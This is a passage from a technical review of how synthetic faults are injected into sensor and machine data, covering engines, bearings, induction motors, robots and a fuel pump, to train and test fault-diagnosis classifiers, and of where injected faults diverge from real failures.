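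The other benchmark is LiU-ICE, from Linköping University in Sweden. Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025), in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*, ran a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench through a standard driving cycle of about 30 minutes. After two minutes, they multiplied one sensor's signal by a constant factor inside the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine, and kept the fault active to the end. The control unit therefore acted on the wrong value, and the engine's real response could carry the fault into other signals through the feedback loops. They created leaks by opening a valve on the intake manifold, with an opening of 4 or 6 millimetres.

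Six teams built diagnosis programs for LiU-ICE in 2024, training them on one healthy recording and seven faulty ones. Jung and colleagues tested the programs on fault sizes the teams had not seen. Across teams, detection rates ranged from 78.6 to 97.2 percent, and false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 70 percent. When a program detected a fault correctly, it ranked the true cause first 37.2 to 85.5 percent of the time, depending on the team.

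Some of the difficulty came from the choice of training faults. The training recordings for the manifold pressure sensor contained only readings that were too low. When the reading was 15 percent too high, one program detected a fault at every time step but never identified the right sensor. Jung and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to changes in the surrounding air pressure and temperature. The competition tested six programs on faults injected in only one way, so its scores do not separate the effect of feedback from these other problems.

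### Injecting ahead of the controller

An engineer without a spare engine can inject the fault into a simulation, between the simulated sensor and the controller. The simulated machine runs normally until the fault begins. After that, the controller bases its commands on the altered reading, the machine responds, and the program records every signal. The recording should contain the altered reading, as a real machine's log would, but the simulator can store the true value separately for checking.

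A hardware-in-the-loop rig does the same with a physical control unit, which exchanges signals in real time with a computer that simulates the rest of the machine. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2026) connected a control unit to a simulated car with a petrol engine. They altered signals on the link between the two without changing the control software or the car model.

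Ten seconds into one drive, they froze the reading of the engine-speed sensor. The engine's actual speed rose from its normal 750 revolutions per minute to 2,300, and the control unit could not bring it back until about 180 seconds into the drive. Further deviations followed when the car accelerated or braked sharply. Freezing the same reading in a stored recording would have produced a flat line for engine speed, while the other signals still showed an engine idling at 750.

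Another fault, lost data packets from the accelerator pedal sensor, barely showed in the car's speed or the engine's speed until 75 seconds into the drive, when the car began to jerk. Because of delays like this, a program that marks every window after the onset as faulty will also mark windows in which the machine still behaves normally.

Abboush and colleagues collected two healthy recordings, 18 with a single fault and 30 with two faults at once. In one of the double faults, the pedal reading was stuck and the engine-speed reading arrived late, and the car slowed to 18 km/h when it should have been accelerating. The rig can produce such interactions because the controller responds to both errors together. However, each recording takes a full drive in real time, whereas Dahiya and Gupta could produce 31,500 altered groups by arithmetic. The response is also only as realistic as the model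 of the car.

Record-only injection is still reasonable for a sensor if no controller, safety cut-out or calculation uses its reading, because nothing in the machine can respond to the fault. The engineer can check this in the control software's list of inputs before altering any data. For other sensors, a few runs on a rig or simulator would show how much the altered data differs from what the machine would produce with that fault.

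### Checks for every injected example

Limiting the number of sensors is one of several plausibility constraints, and a program can test most of them after each injection.

| Constraint | Example of a violation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical range | A fuel flow below zero | Compare each altered reading with the lowest and highest values the sensor can output |
| Rate of change | A slow drift that adds 20 °C in one second | Compare the difference between successive readings with a limit for that fault type |
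| Operating mode | A scaling error in a flow reading while the pump is off | Store the mode with each window and reject combinations outside a permitted list |
| Persistence | A broken sensor that recovers after five readings | Confirm that the fault lasts to the end of the window, unless its type is intermittent |
| Concurrent faults | Five unrelated sensors wrong at once | Count the channels that differ from the healthy copy, with exceptions for listed shared causes |
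| Calculated signals | A pressure changes but the flow calculated from it does not | Recalculate the signal and compare |
| Expert plausibility | A fault that nobody expects in this machine | Store the expert's scores with the rule and skip rules below a threshold |

The range and rate limits should describe the sensor, including its wiring and electronics, not the machine. A disconnected wire can send a reading to the end of its scale even if the machine never comes near that value, and a loose cable can cause a jump that no physical process could. The largest errors in *AquaSense-ICS* are such full-scale faults, including an error of 483,643 ohms in a gas sensor. A filter that accepted only readings the machine could produce would delete these faults, along with most spikes.

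An injection can leave the data unchanged in some operating modes, such as when it multiplies a flow of zero by 0.8. The mode can also affect when a fault begins. Bombarda and colleagues expected the electric bicycle's speed sensor to break during sudden acceleration or braking. The designer of the bicycle's controller confirmed that a condition on the bicycle's state was a better trigger than a fixed time for all eight sensor faults where the team had proposed both triggers.

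By default, the team's software ended a fault as soon as the triggering condition ended, so a sensor that broke during hard braking would have recovered afterwards. The team had to switch on an option that keeps the fault active.

The limit on concurrent faults depends on the purpose. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* uses a limit of two, taken from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262.

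Expert judgments of plausibility are harder to quantify. Bombarda and colleagues asked the controller's designer to rate 15 proposed faults from 1 to 5 for plausibility, frequency and criticality (how serious the consequences would be). They kept a fault if any of the three scores was at least 3. This removed two faults, amplification errors in the speed sensor and the motor position sensor, which both scored 1 on all three scales.

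Ten of the 15 faults scored at least 3 for plausibility. Three more, including a controller output with its sign reversed, stayed on the list for criticality alone. That makes sense in a safety test, where a dangerous fault is worth testing even if it is unlikely. Someone building a training set has more reason to require plausibility and to use the frequency scores to decide how many examples each fault gets. The scores also reflect one designer's judgment of one machine. The sensor faults in LiU-ICE, for example, are all scaling errors, the type that this designer considered least plausible in a bicycle's speed sensor.

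Simulation can also correct the expert. For five of the 13 remaining faults, the simulated bicycle did not behave as the designer predicted. For example, the designer expected noise in the position sensor to cause very high currents and stop the motor. Instead the simulation halted with an error, because the noise produced a position of 0 and the model accepted only 1 to 6. The range check in effect exposed a bug in the model, since a real bicycle would have to handle the invalid value somehow.

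### The diesel-engine study

In a study from October 2026, Dahiya and Gupta tested single-sensor injection both when every test fault was confined to one sensor and when some were not. The 217 healthy measurements are steady operating points of a 12-litre engine on a test bench, at 21 engine speeds. The system monitors five sensors in the intake and exhaust: air temperature, air pressure, air flow, the share of recirculated exhaust gas and the concentration of nitrogen oxides. In each of seven rounds, they kept all measurements at three speeds for testing and trained on the rest. They repeated the rounds with three different random seeds.

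The system works through 20 operating points at a time in five steps:

1. It predicts each sensor's healthy reading from the engine's speed and torque and the other four sensors.
2. It raises an alarm if enough of the 20 points disagree with the predictions by an unusual amount.
3. It looks for the faulty sensor by trying replacements.
4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, chooses one of five fault types.
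5. A final model estimates whether the diagnosis is right, and the system withholds it if the estimate is too low.

The third step deals with a side effect of comparing sensors. Air pressure helps to predict air flow and nitrogen oxides, so a wrong pressure reading makes the predictions for these two healthy sensors wrong, and one of them may show the largest mismatch. The system therefore uses speed, torque and one other sensor to estimate what the suspected sensor should have read. It replaces the reading with this estimate and checks whether the prediction for a third sensor improves. The test relies on the other sensors being healthy, which injecting a fault into only one sensor guarantees.

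Among groups that raised an alarm, the system picked the right sensor 96.7 percent of the time. Simply choosing the sensor with the largest mismatch, after an adjustment for how uncertain each prediction was, did equally well at 97.4 percent. Identifying the fault type as well was harder:

| Injected fault | Groups | Diagnosed | Correct among those diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 9,450 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
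| Scaling error | 6,300 | 46.5% | 63.1% |
| Added noise | 6,300 | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Intermittent zeros | 6,300 | 81.8% | 96.0% |
| Capped readings | 3,150 | 27.6% | 65.2% |
| All | 31,500 | 77.3% | 92.1% |

The overall figures partly depend on the mix of faults. Offsets make up 30 percent of the groups and capped readings 10 percent. With each fault type weighted equally, the system diagnoses 70.4 percent of groups and gets 90.5 percent of those right. It correctly diagnoses only 18 percent of groups with capped readings, because it gives no diagnosis for most of them and a wrong one for a third of the rest.

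The 92.1 percent figure also excludes healthy engines. Dahiya and Gupta tested 2,520 healthy groups, and the system diagnosed a fault in 169 of them, or 6.7 percent. All 169 came from the round that held out 550, 1,200 and 1,400 revolutions per minute. In that round, the system diagnosed faults in 90 of 120 healthy groups with one random seed, 79 with another and none with the third. The other 18 combinations of round and seed produced no false diagnoses, so the 6.7 percent average comes entirely from two runs in which the system misdiagnosed most healthy groups.

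Even so, the average matters a lot where faults are rare. If 1 group in 100 were faulty, the share of faulty hours that Dahiya and Gupta assume when they calculate emissions, then 100 of every 10,000 groups would be faulty. The system would diagnose faults in 77 of them, 71 correctly. It would also diagnose faults in about 660 of the 9,900 healthy groups, so fewer than one in ten of its diagnoses would be right.

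A variant that allowed for correlations between the sensors' errors did worse on the faulty groups, diagnosing 63.4 percent of them and getting 87.1 percent of those diagnoses right. But it diagnosed faults in only 0.2 percent of healthy groups. If 1 percent of groups were again faulty, about two thirds of its diagnoses would be right. This estimate is rough because it rests on about five false diagnoses, but the gap between the two variants is large.

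Dahiya and Gupta then violated the single-sensor constraint by raising one sensor's readings by 1.5 standard deviations and lowering another's by the same amount. The system raised an alarm for all 3,150 groups, but in 98.2 percent of them it reported a single sensor with one of its five known fault types, much as it did with stuck readings and load-dependent offsets. A technician who followed the report would replace at most one of the two bad sensors.

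A smaller experiment suggests that a second search could help with double faults. After the system replaced the first suspected reading with its estimate, substantial disagreement remained in 99.9 percent of cases with two faulty sensors and in 15.2 percent of healthy cases. The second search then found both faulty sensors in 86.1 percent of the double faults. The experiment used only one offset size and did not identify fault types, and the main system does not include the second search.

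A separate test added a fuel-flow sensor and corrected its readings when they appeared faulty. The system corrected 7,803 of the 11,591 fuel readings that the injections had changed, and altered none of the 82,804 sound ones. Under the 1 percent assumption, this cut the average error in calculated carbon dioxide emissions by 83.8 percent. But some injections had made the fuel flow negative, which is impossible in a running engine. An offset of up to three standard deviations can easily exceed the small fuel flow of an idling engine. Dahiya and Gupta left these negative readings in the calculation wherever the system did not correct them. A range check at the time of injection would have found all the negative readings.

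All the diesel faults are also record-only. Each operating point is a steady state with no time data, so altering the recorded air pressure changes one number and the engine does not respond. In a moving lorry, the engine's controller might adjust the air or the fuel in response to the wrong reading.

Dahiya and Gupta also tried a simpler procedure on simulated aircraft engines from the benchmark that Bolemant and Noethen present in *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench*. The engines wear gradually in several components while sensor faults come and go, so a diagnosis program has to distinguish wear from bad readings. The benchmark includes each sensor's clean value alongside the faulty one, and has separate subsets for single and multiple faults.

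On 84 engines with single-sensor steps and drifts, the procedure detected 36.9 percent of the faulty rows and raised alarms on 5.1 percent of the healthy ones. It named the right sensor in 89.4 percent of the faults it detected. Detection depended almost entirely on the size of the error. The procedure detected less than 10 percent of errors smaller than three standard deviations of the normal prediction error, and all errors above five. Many of the small errors were drifts that had just begun. Bolemant and Noethen add the sensor faults to the output of a physical model of the engine, so the simulated engine does not respond to them either.

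## How are machine failures written into healthy signals?

A component fault is harder to write into a recording than a sensor fault, because the damage changes the machine and the sensors measure that change correctly. Adding an offset or freezing a reading doesn't reproduce the signal of a pitted bearing. For some parts, though, engineers know which frequencies the damage adds to a signal, so they can calculate that addition and add it to a healthy recording, which keeps the machine's own background signal. This method, called signature injection, works best for rotating machines, because the effects of their damage repeat with the rotation. The alternative is to simulate the whole damaged machine and calculate every reading from the equations.

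### A pitted bearing

In a typical ball bearing, the inner ring turns with the shaft, the outer ring stays still, and a cage keeps the balls evenly spaced between them. If the outer ring has a pit, every passing ball strikes it. *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) lists the speeds for a nine-ball bearing on a widely used test rig at Case Western Reserve University. For each turn of the shaft, the cage makes 0.3983 turns, so 9 × 0.3983, or 3.585, balls pass a fixed point on the outer ring. The inner ring makes 0.6017 turns relative to the cage per shaft turn, so 5.415 balls strike a pit there.

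At 1,797 revolutions per minute, the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, and a pit in the outer ring causes 107.4 impacts a second. These impacts are about 112 readings apart when the sensor takes 12,000 readings a second. A pit in the inner ring causes 162.2 impacts a second, about 74 readings apart.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula for the synthetic signal at time t:

signal(t) = Σ Aᵢ × s(t − iT) + β × n(t)

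- T is the time between impacts, 9.3 milliseconds for the outer ring in this example.
- s is the shape of one impact, a smooth bump that lasts 5 percent of T, or about six readings.
- Aᵢ is the height of impact number i.
- n is a recording of a healthy bearing.
- β is the level of that background, which the program draws at random between 0.25 and 2.

A real impact makes the metal around the bearing vibrate at its resonant frequencies. Wang and colleagues assume these frequencies are unknown, so they use a filter that spreads the energy of each injected impact over nearly the whole frequency range, which makes the fault visible in any band. The eightfold range of β covers both faults that stand out from the background and faults that are nearly hidden by it.

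The height Aᵢ depends on which ring has the pit. Under a sideways load, the balls press hardest on one side of the bearing. A pit in the inner ring rotates through that loaded side once per shaft turn, so its impacts grow and fade in a cycle. A pitted ball goes through a similar cycle at the speed of the cage, according to *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025). Wang and colleagues write the cycle as a sum of cosines with weights 1, 0.76, 0.38, 0.11 and 0.05. For the inner-ring pit above, the first six impacts have these heights:

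| Impact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (ms) | 0 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| Height | 2.30 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.89 |

The shaft completes its turn at 33.4 milliseconds and the cycle starts again. In a frequency spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency, the cycle produces sidebands, smaller peaks on either side of the defect frequency, spaced one shaft frequency apart. The program also multiplies the height of each impact by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, since no two impacts are quite alike. Wang and colleagues chose the weights as typical of a bearing with a sideways load and did not tune them to real faults.

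A pit in the outer ring stays fixed relative to the load, so it needs no such cycle, but its position directly affects the vibration. For this reason, the experimenters on the Case Western rig, who cut pits into the bearings with electric sparks, placed outer-ring pits at three positions (Case Western Reserve University, *Apparatus & Procedures*). The formula has no term for the pit's position. The random background level can imitate the weaker impacts of a pit far from the load, but not a change in the shape of the impacts.

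### What the comparison with real faults revealed

Wang and colleagues converted every recording into an envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat and is largely unaffected by the pitch at which the metal rings. They also expressed frequency in multiples of the shaft speed, so an outer-ring pit in the Case Western bearing appears at 3.585 at any speed. They needed this for their second dataset, which came from wind turbines whose generators ran at 900 to 1,700 revolutions per minute.

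The main peaks of a real inner-ring fault on the Case Western rig roughly matched the synthetic ones. However, the real fault had more sidebands, lacked the second harmonic (the peak at twice the defect frequency), and had slightly higher defect frequencies than the formula predicts. The classifier's input had 1,000 values covering 0 to 30 times the shaft speed, so a 1 percent shift would move the inner-ring peak by about two values. A classifier trained on exactly placed peaks might not work well with that shift.

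The wind turbine example showed the benefit of a real background. Wang and colleagues found interference of unknown origin in the spectrum of a healthy generator bearing, and it carried over realistically into the synthetic outer-ring fault. A simulated bearing would have lacked this interference because its source was unknown. The synthetic fault still did not match the real one perfectly, so Wang and colleagues added domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled real recordings in training.

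The formula also spaces the impacts perfectly evenly, but real balls slip as well as roll, so the spacing varies. Li and colleagues simulate this by shifting each impact at random by up to eight readings either way, with about 109 readings between impacts. With slip of that size, the peak at the defect frequency keeps 97 percent of its height, the peak at three times that frequency keeps 71 percent, and the peak at six times keeps 13 percent. The lost energy spreads into neighbouring frequencies. An engineer could add the same random shift to Wang and colleagues' formula with one more term.

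### Broken bars in an electric motor

Faults also leave signatures in the current that feeds an induction motor. The motor's fixed windings produce a rotating magnetic field, which turns the rotor by inducing currents in its metal bars. The rotor turns slightly more slowly than the field, and the difference, as a fraction of the field's speed, is called the slip.

With a 50 Hz supply and 3 percent slip, the rotor turns at the equivalent of 48.5 Hz and the currents in its bars alternate at 1.5 Hz. In a healthy rotor these currents create a field that runs 1.5 Hz ahead of the rotor, so it passes the fixed windings at 50 Hz. A broken bar makes the rotor uneven, which adds a field that runs backward relative to the rotor. That field passes the windings at 48.5 − 1.5 = 47 Hz and induces a current at that frequency. The extra current makes the motor's torque pulse, and the resulting ripple in speed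 adds another component at 53 Hz. For any slip s, these sidebands lie at (1 ± 2s) times the supply frequency.

*Condition Monitoring of Induction Machines* gives a rule of thumb for the size of the two sidebands that broken rotor bars add to a motor's current. Their combined size, as a fraction of the main current, roughly equals the number of adjacent broken bars divided by the total number of bars. One broken bar out of 34 gives about 3 percent, or 1.5 percent for each sideband. An engineer could therefore simulate this fault by adding two sine waves, at 47 and 53 Hz, to a healthy current recording, each with 1.5 percent of the main current's amplitude.

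The resulting signal would be incomplete. *Detection of Broken Rotor Bars in Cage Induction Motors* reports that the total current also rose when bars were broken, and that in unloaded motors the component at three times the supply frequency shrank. The rule for the size leaves out magnetic saturation (when iron cannot carry much more field), magnetic unevenness in the rotor, and currents that pass between bars. *Condition Monitoring of Induction Machines* warns that these can cause false and missed alarms.

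A healthy rotor can also produce the fault signature. *Broken Rotor Bar Detection Based on Steady-State Stray Flux Signals* describes research finding that a rotor with as many cooling channels as magnetic poles can trigger a false alarm or hide a real break. Healthy recordings from that motor would at least include the effect of the channels, so it makes sense to record each motor design separately. Injection cannot help much with a partly broken bar because, as *Convolutional Neural Network and Motor Current Signature Analysis during the Transient State* points out, its sideband barely differs from a healthy motor's.

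### Signature-Guided Data Augmentation

In 2025, Ali and colleagues based a training method on these signatures. They cut healthy current recordings into one-second pieces, converted each into a decibel-scale spectrum, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. To make a faulty example, they added a bell-shaped peak at each frequency where the chosen fault should appear. For broken bars, these frequencies are the sidebands described above. For a short circuit between turns of the winding, they are odd multiples of the supply frequency plus or minus multiples of the rotation frequency.

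The program draws the height, width and exact position of each peak at random and makes new faults for every pass through the training data. The random position allows for uncertainty about the motor. The second motor needed this allowance because its listed speed of 1,470 revolutions per minute equals 24.5 Hz, but its listed rotation frequency is 23.33 Hz.

Some of the choices have little to do with physics. The tallest peaks can be as high as the largest value in the spectrum, which in a motor current is normally the supply peak, although one broken bar should produce a sideband only 1 or 2 percent as high. Each injected change is also equally likely to be a peak or a dip, whereas a broken bar normally raises the spectrum at its sidebands. The average faulty spectrum is therefore the same as the average healthy one. This probably explains why logistic regression and a linear support vector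 machine, two simple classifiers that score a spectrum by a weighted sum, were right only half the time about whether a motor was faulty. A ResNet-18, a neural network that can recognise more complex patterns, was right 98 percent of the time.

That 98 percent, and the 80 percent the same network scored when it also had to name the fault, come from tests on synthetic faults. Ali and colleagues also tested on real ones. Their main dataset has 341 recordings from a type of 1.5-kilowatt motor at six loads: 128 healthy, 77 with a short circuit and 136 with a broken rotor bar. They compared the network trained without real faults with networks trained on increasing numbers of real faults. The table shows the share of held-out recordings classified correctly. The networks trained on real faults are convolutional.

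| Faults in the training data | Healthy or faulty? | Which of three conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real | 93% | 81% |
| 50 real | 97% | 90% |
| 100 real | 98% | 96% |
| 200 real | 100% | 99% |
| Synthetic only | 100% | 85% |

Training on synthetic faults worked about as well as training on 200 real ones for detecting a fault, but only as well as training on 20 to 50 for identifying its type. Ali and colleagues describe the second result as matching or exceeding models trained on more than 100 real faults, which holds only for the weakest of their three networks. The comparison is a little unfair to the synthetic faults because the dataset has no short circuits below 60 percent load, so a network trained on real recordings could learn that any fault at light load is a broken bar.

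The method also failed at light load. At zero load, the network's macro F1 for naming the condition (the average of the F1 scores for the three categories) fell to about 0.30. Ali and colleagues liken this to random guessing, but the network still separated faulty motors from healthy ones perfectly. The zero-load recordings contain only healthy motors and motors with broken bars. A network that recognised every healthy motor and labelled every broken bar a short circuit would score one third, close to the measured 0.30.

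Slip is a likely reason. An unloaded motor turns almost as fast as its field, so the sidebands move towards the supply frequency. At a slip of 0.2 percent they would be at 49.8 and 50.2 Hz, and a one-second recording cannot separate frequencies less than about 1 Hz apart. Ali and colleagues list a single slip for this motor, 7.3 percent, which matches its rated speed and puts the sidebands at 42.7 and 57.3 Hz. If they used that value for every load, the synthetic broken bars at light load had their peaks in the wrong place. Longer recordings and a slip measured at each load would address both problems. Ali and colleagues advise recording the healthy motor at its working load, or at full load if it only has periodic inspections.

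They repeated the test on a 17-kilowatt motor after retraining the network with faults injected into that motor's healthy current. The network recognised 95 percent of the one-second pieces from real faults and all the healthy ones. But they had only three recordings of this motor, one for each condition, so the healthy test pieces came from the same recording as the training data. The experiment also included no bearing faults, which cause almost half of all induction motor failures, according to figures that Ali and colleagues cite.

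### Letting the equations produce the fault

Signature injection requires someone to know the effect of the damage in advance, but a physical simulation can calculate that effect for every sensor from only a description of the damage. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (Van Esch, Ghanipoor and colleagues, 2024) uses such a simulation for the robots that carry silicon wafers inside chip-making machines. Two motors drive the arms through belts, and sensors measure only the motors' angles. In a healthy robot, the belts keep the hand that holds the wafer at an angle halfway between those of the two arms.

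Van Esch and colleagues simulated a broken belt in a robot's lower arm because real tests would have destroyed robots. When the belt breaks, the hand swings freely, so the simulation switches at that moment to equations with one more moving part, starting from the hand's last healthy position and speed. The loose hand pulls on the arms, which pull on the motors, and the simulated controller responds. The trace in the motor angles depends on how the robot was moving when the belt broke, so an engineer could not reproduce it by adding a fixed pattern to a healthy recording.

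Robots of this kind have few moving parts, so their equations are short. To model a motor's magnetic field, engineers use the finite element method, which divides the machine into thousands of small cells and solves the field equations in each. *Bi-Directional Digital Twin Prototype Anchoring* (Xia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model of a 2.2-kilowatt motor. It required the dimensions of the motor's parts, the number of turns in its windings, and cells as small as a quarter of a millimetre in the gap between rotor and stator. The model covers only a flat cross-section, because a three-dimensional simulation would have taken far more computing.

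Xia and colleagues created three faults by changing the model:

- For a broken bar, they reduced the bar's electrical conductivity almost to that of an insulator.
- For a winding fault, they lowered the resistance of one winding by 5 percent.
- For an off-centre rotor, they moved it by 0.01 inches, which is nearly half of the 0.55-millimetre gap.

The simulated broken bar closely follows what happens in a real motor, and the simulation itself calculated how the neighbouring bars take over the current. The winding fault, modelled as a lower resistance, is a rougher approximation. In a real short circuit, the shorted turns form a closed loop that carries its own current, which a lower resistance does not reproduce.

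Xia and colleagues then compared simulated and measured currents. The median correlation was about 0.993 for the healthy motor, the broken bar and the off-centre rotor, and 0.973 for the winding fault. These correlations are weak evidence that the simulation reproduces the faults, because the supply frequency dominates both waveforms. Adding two sidebands of 1.5 percent to a pure sine wave leaves its correlation with the original at 0.9998, so a model with no broken bar would also have matched the broken-bar measurements closely.

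Xia and colleagues also checked that each fault strengthened the current at the frequencies that theory predicts. In the simulation, the broken bar raised the current at those frequencies by 73.5 decibels on average, a factor of several thousand. A rise that large suggests the simulated healthy motor had almost no current there, whereas real healthy motors have some unevenness. They conclude that the simulated data can supply diagnostic knowledge but cannot replace measurements.

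Faster models exist, but they are less accurate. *Partial Inductance Model of Induction Machines for Fault Diagnosis* (Pineda-Sanchez, Puche-Panadero and colleagues, 2018) describes finite element models as the most accurate for motors but too slow for uses that need quick answers. The paper's faster model assumes negligible saturation and an even gap between rotor and stator. Saturation is one of the effects that distort the size of broken-bar sidebands, so neglecting it is a weakness the faster model shares with the rule of thumb.

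*Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bearing classifier trained on real healthy data and an adjustable mixture of real and simulated fault data. If the mixture contains no real faults, every simulated window is faulty and every real one is healthy, so a classifier can succeed by learning to tell simulations from recordings. Injecting faults into healthy recordings largely avoids this problem because both categories share the same background. A hybrid method in the review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* narrows the difference between simulated and real data by combining simulated bearing faults with characteristics extracted from the real machine's healthy data.

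### A fuel pump from a catalogue

Simulation is most attractive where no recordings exist. *Avionic Main Fuel Pump Simulation and Fault-Diagnosis Benchmark* (Janzen, Moddemann and colleagues, 2026) simulates the main fuel pump of an aircraft engine because real operating data are effectively unavailable. The model includes the pump, the metering valve that the pilot's throttle controls, a bypass that returns surplus fuel, a relief valve and the injector nozzles.

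The simulations covered nine faults, one at a time: leaks in the pump and the relief valve, a change in the volume the pump delivers per turn, wrong openings in the metering and bypass valves, excess pressure from the tank, two sensor dropouts and added noise. The data consist of 1,000 runs of 30 seconds for healthy operation and for each fault. A pump leak changes the flows to the engine and the bypass and the pressures along the line, because the same equations link them. An engineer adding that leak to a recording by hand would have to work out each change separately and keep them consistent.

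The consistency does not make the values right. Janzen and colleagues had no detailed measurements or dimensions of the pump, so they worked backwards from a manufacturer's catalogue and filled the gaps:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at inlet and outlet | 2 and 69 bar | Catalogue data |
| Volumetric efficiency (share of the pumped volume that does not leak back) | 0.9 | Assumption |
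| Fuel delivered per turn, before leakage | 40.7 cm³ | Calculated from the assumed efficiency |
| Share of the flow through the bypass | 19 to 93% | Another group's system with a tenth of the flow |
| Injector nozzle area | 25 mm² | Ten times the area in that smaller system |

The volume per turn would be about 43 cubic centimetres if the true efficiency were 0.85 instead of 0.9, and about 39 if it were 0.95. A change in that volume is one of the nine faults, so a wrong guess could build a mild version of the fault into the healthy data. Janzen and colleagues also used inconsistent flow figures, calculating the volume per turn from 58 gallons (about 220 litres) a minute but using 144 litres a minute to scale up the flows from the smaller system.

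Other simplifications limit which faults the model can simulate. It keeps the fuel at a constant temperature and leaves out cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form at low pressure and damage the pump as they collapse. Its sensors respond instantly, and every run uses the same throttle movements.

Janzen and colleagues tested an anomaly detector on the simulated data, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the detector catches a fault without false alarms. It scored above 0.97 for six of the nine faults, 0.87 for the excess tank pressure, 0.53 for the bypass valve and 0 for the added noise, which looked like the normal noise in the simulation. Most of the simulated faults therefore differ clearly from simulated healthy operation. It is unknown whether a worn pump on an aircraft would look like the simulated one, and Janzen and colleagues list a comparison with real pump measurements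 as future work.

### When to trust each method

Signature injection is most credible for early damage, which adds a small component to the signal and leaves the rest of the machine's behaviour almost unchanged. As damage becomes more severe, the healthy background resembles the machine's real behaviour less. The injected frequency should be calculable from the machine's geometry and speed, which the engineer can measure, and the recording must be long enough to separate that frequency from nearby ones. The healthy recordings should cover the loads at which the classifier will be used. Ali and colleagues' method met these conditions for detecting faults near full load, but not for identifying the type of fault at zero load.

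A simulation is the better choice when the damage changes how parts move or how fluid flows, when several sensors respond together, or when a controller reacts. The engineer can first check that it reproduces healthy measurements, including at loads not used to set it up. This does not test the simulated fault, which also needs to be compared with at least one real or seeded fault in the part of the signal where the fault appears. For Xia and colleagues' motor, that would mean comparing sideband heights in the real and simulated currents rather than whole waveforms.

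When a simulation parameter is a guess, the simulations should cover a range of values. For example, Janzen and colleagues' pump could be simulated with efficiencies from 0.85 to 0.95, both healthy and faulty, so that a classifier trained on all the simulations could not rely on the efficiency being exactly 0.9. Covering the range takes more computing time, which matters little for a pump model but a lot for a finite element model.

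### Faults without a signature

Many faults have no formula. Ali and colleagues group misalignments, loose components and structural weaknesses under "unknown mechanical defects", whose symptoms are abnormal vibration and noise. Some of these count as unknown only within a particular method. Pineda-Sanchez and colleagues, for instance, give a frequency formula for mechanical looseness in a motor, so an engineer should search the literature before concluding that a fault has no formula. The search will not help with others, such as the oil leak in the Porto compressor, which has no characteristic frequency and could not show one in readings taken every ten seconds anyway.

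Inventing a pattern for such a fault would be worse than leaving it out, because the operator would believe the classifier could detect it. The operator can still monitor for departures from normal, or seed the fault if a spare machine is available.

None of these methods work for faults that leave no usable trace in the existing sensors. Van Esch and colleagues also simulated robot arms that gradually tilt out of their plane. Their method could detect a tilt of 2 degrees, but at about 0.06 degrees its output looked the same before and after the fault. They propose adding sensors that measure vertical movement, which the tilt affects more directly.

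## How do injected faults differ from real failures?

A classifier trained on injected faults learns whatever separates them from the healthy recordings. When a real fault leaves different traces, the classifier can miss it, mislabel it or raise false alarms.

### One cause, several symptoms

Most injection rules apply one formula at a time, but damage to a real sensor often has several effects at once. In *Sensing the Unknowns*, Attarha and Förster (2024) compared healthy air-quality sensors with ones that had aged, overheated or collected soil. In all four experiments, the faulty readings were too complicated for a single formula. In sensors that measure carbon dioxide by how much infrared light it absorbs, a failing lamp can cause an offset, a gain error, a drift or a stuck reading. Attarha and Förster recommend injecting an offset, a gain error and noise together.

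Suppose an ageing humidity sensor has a gain of 0.8 and an offset of +6 points. At a true humidity of 30 percent it reads 30, which is correct, but at 80 percent it reads 70. A classifier trained only on pure offsets has learned from faults whose error is the same at every humidity. It may classify this sensor as healthy on dry days and faulty on damp ones, and an operator could easily dismiss the alarms as noise.

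A rule for injecting faults can leave out part of a real fault. Turowski, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined quarter-hourly readings from about 600 smart electricity meters on a research campus in *Modeling and Generating Synthetic Anomalies for Energy and Power Time Series*. Some of the power records fell to zero for a while and then spiked, probably because the meter had stopped transmitting and the first reading afterwards included all the energy used in the meantime. The table applies their formula to made-up readings and compares the result with a plain dropout.

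| Quarter-hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True power (kW) | 40 | 42 | 41 | 43 | 40 |
| Plain dropout | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Interrupted transmission | 40 | 21 | 0 | 105 | 40 |

The formula keeps a random share of the first affected reading, here half, and moves the rest to the end, so the three affected readings still add up to 126. Plain dropouts don't produce a high final reading like the 105 here, so a classifier trained on them will probably report a spike if a window begins just after the zero. A technician will then look for a loose cable when the fault is in the data link.

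### Damage that grows, pauses and returns

Injection rules usually switch a fault on at one reading and leave it on. In the NASA experiment, even the mechanical damage appeared in full from one second to the next. Real damage usually develops more slowly. For example, soil built up on one of Attarha and Förster's sensors over four days. A drift that slow looks like a constant offset in any ten-minute window, so a classifier that has learned to look for a step or a visible slope would find neither.

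Other faults come and go. A loose contact may open only while the machine vibrates, and a crack may open under load and then close. Ali and colleagues classify each recording by a majority vote over its windows. This suits a broken rotor bar, which stays broken, but if a contact opened in only four windows out of ten, the recording would be classified as healthy.

### Faults tied to weather, load and age

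Real faults often depend on the conditions at the time, but an injection program that picks onsets at random produces faults unrelated to them. Water vapour can distort the readings of an infrared carbon dioxide sensor, according to Attarha and Förster, and high temperatures can change the light from its lamp. If the onsets are random, humidity in the training data is unrelated to whether the carbon dioxide reading is wrong, so the classifier learns to ignore it, even though a humid day would be the best clue in the real building.

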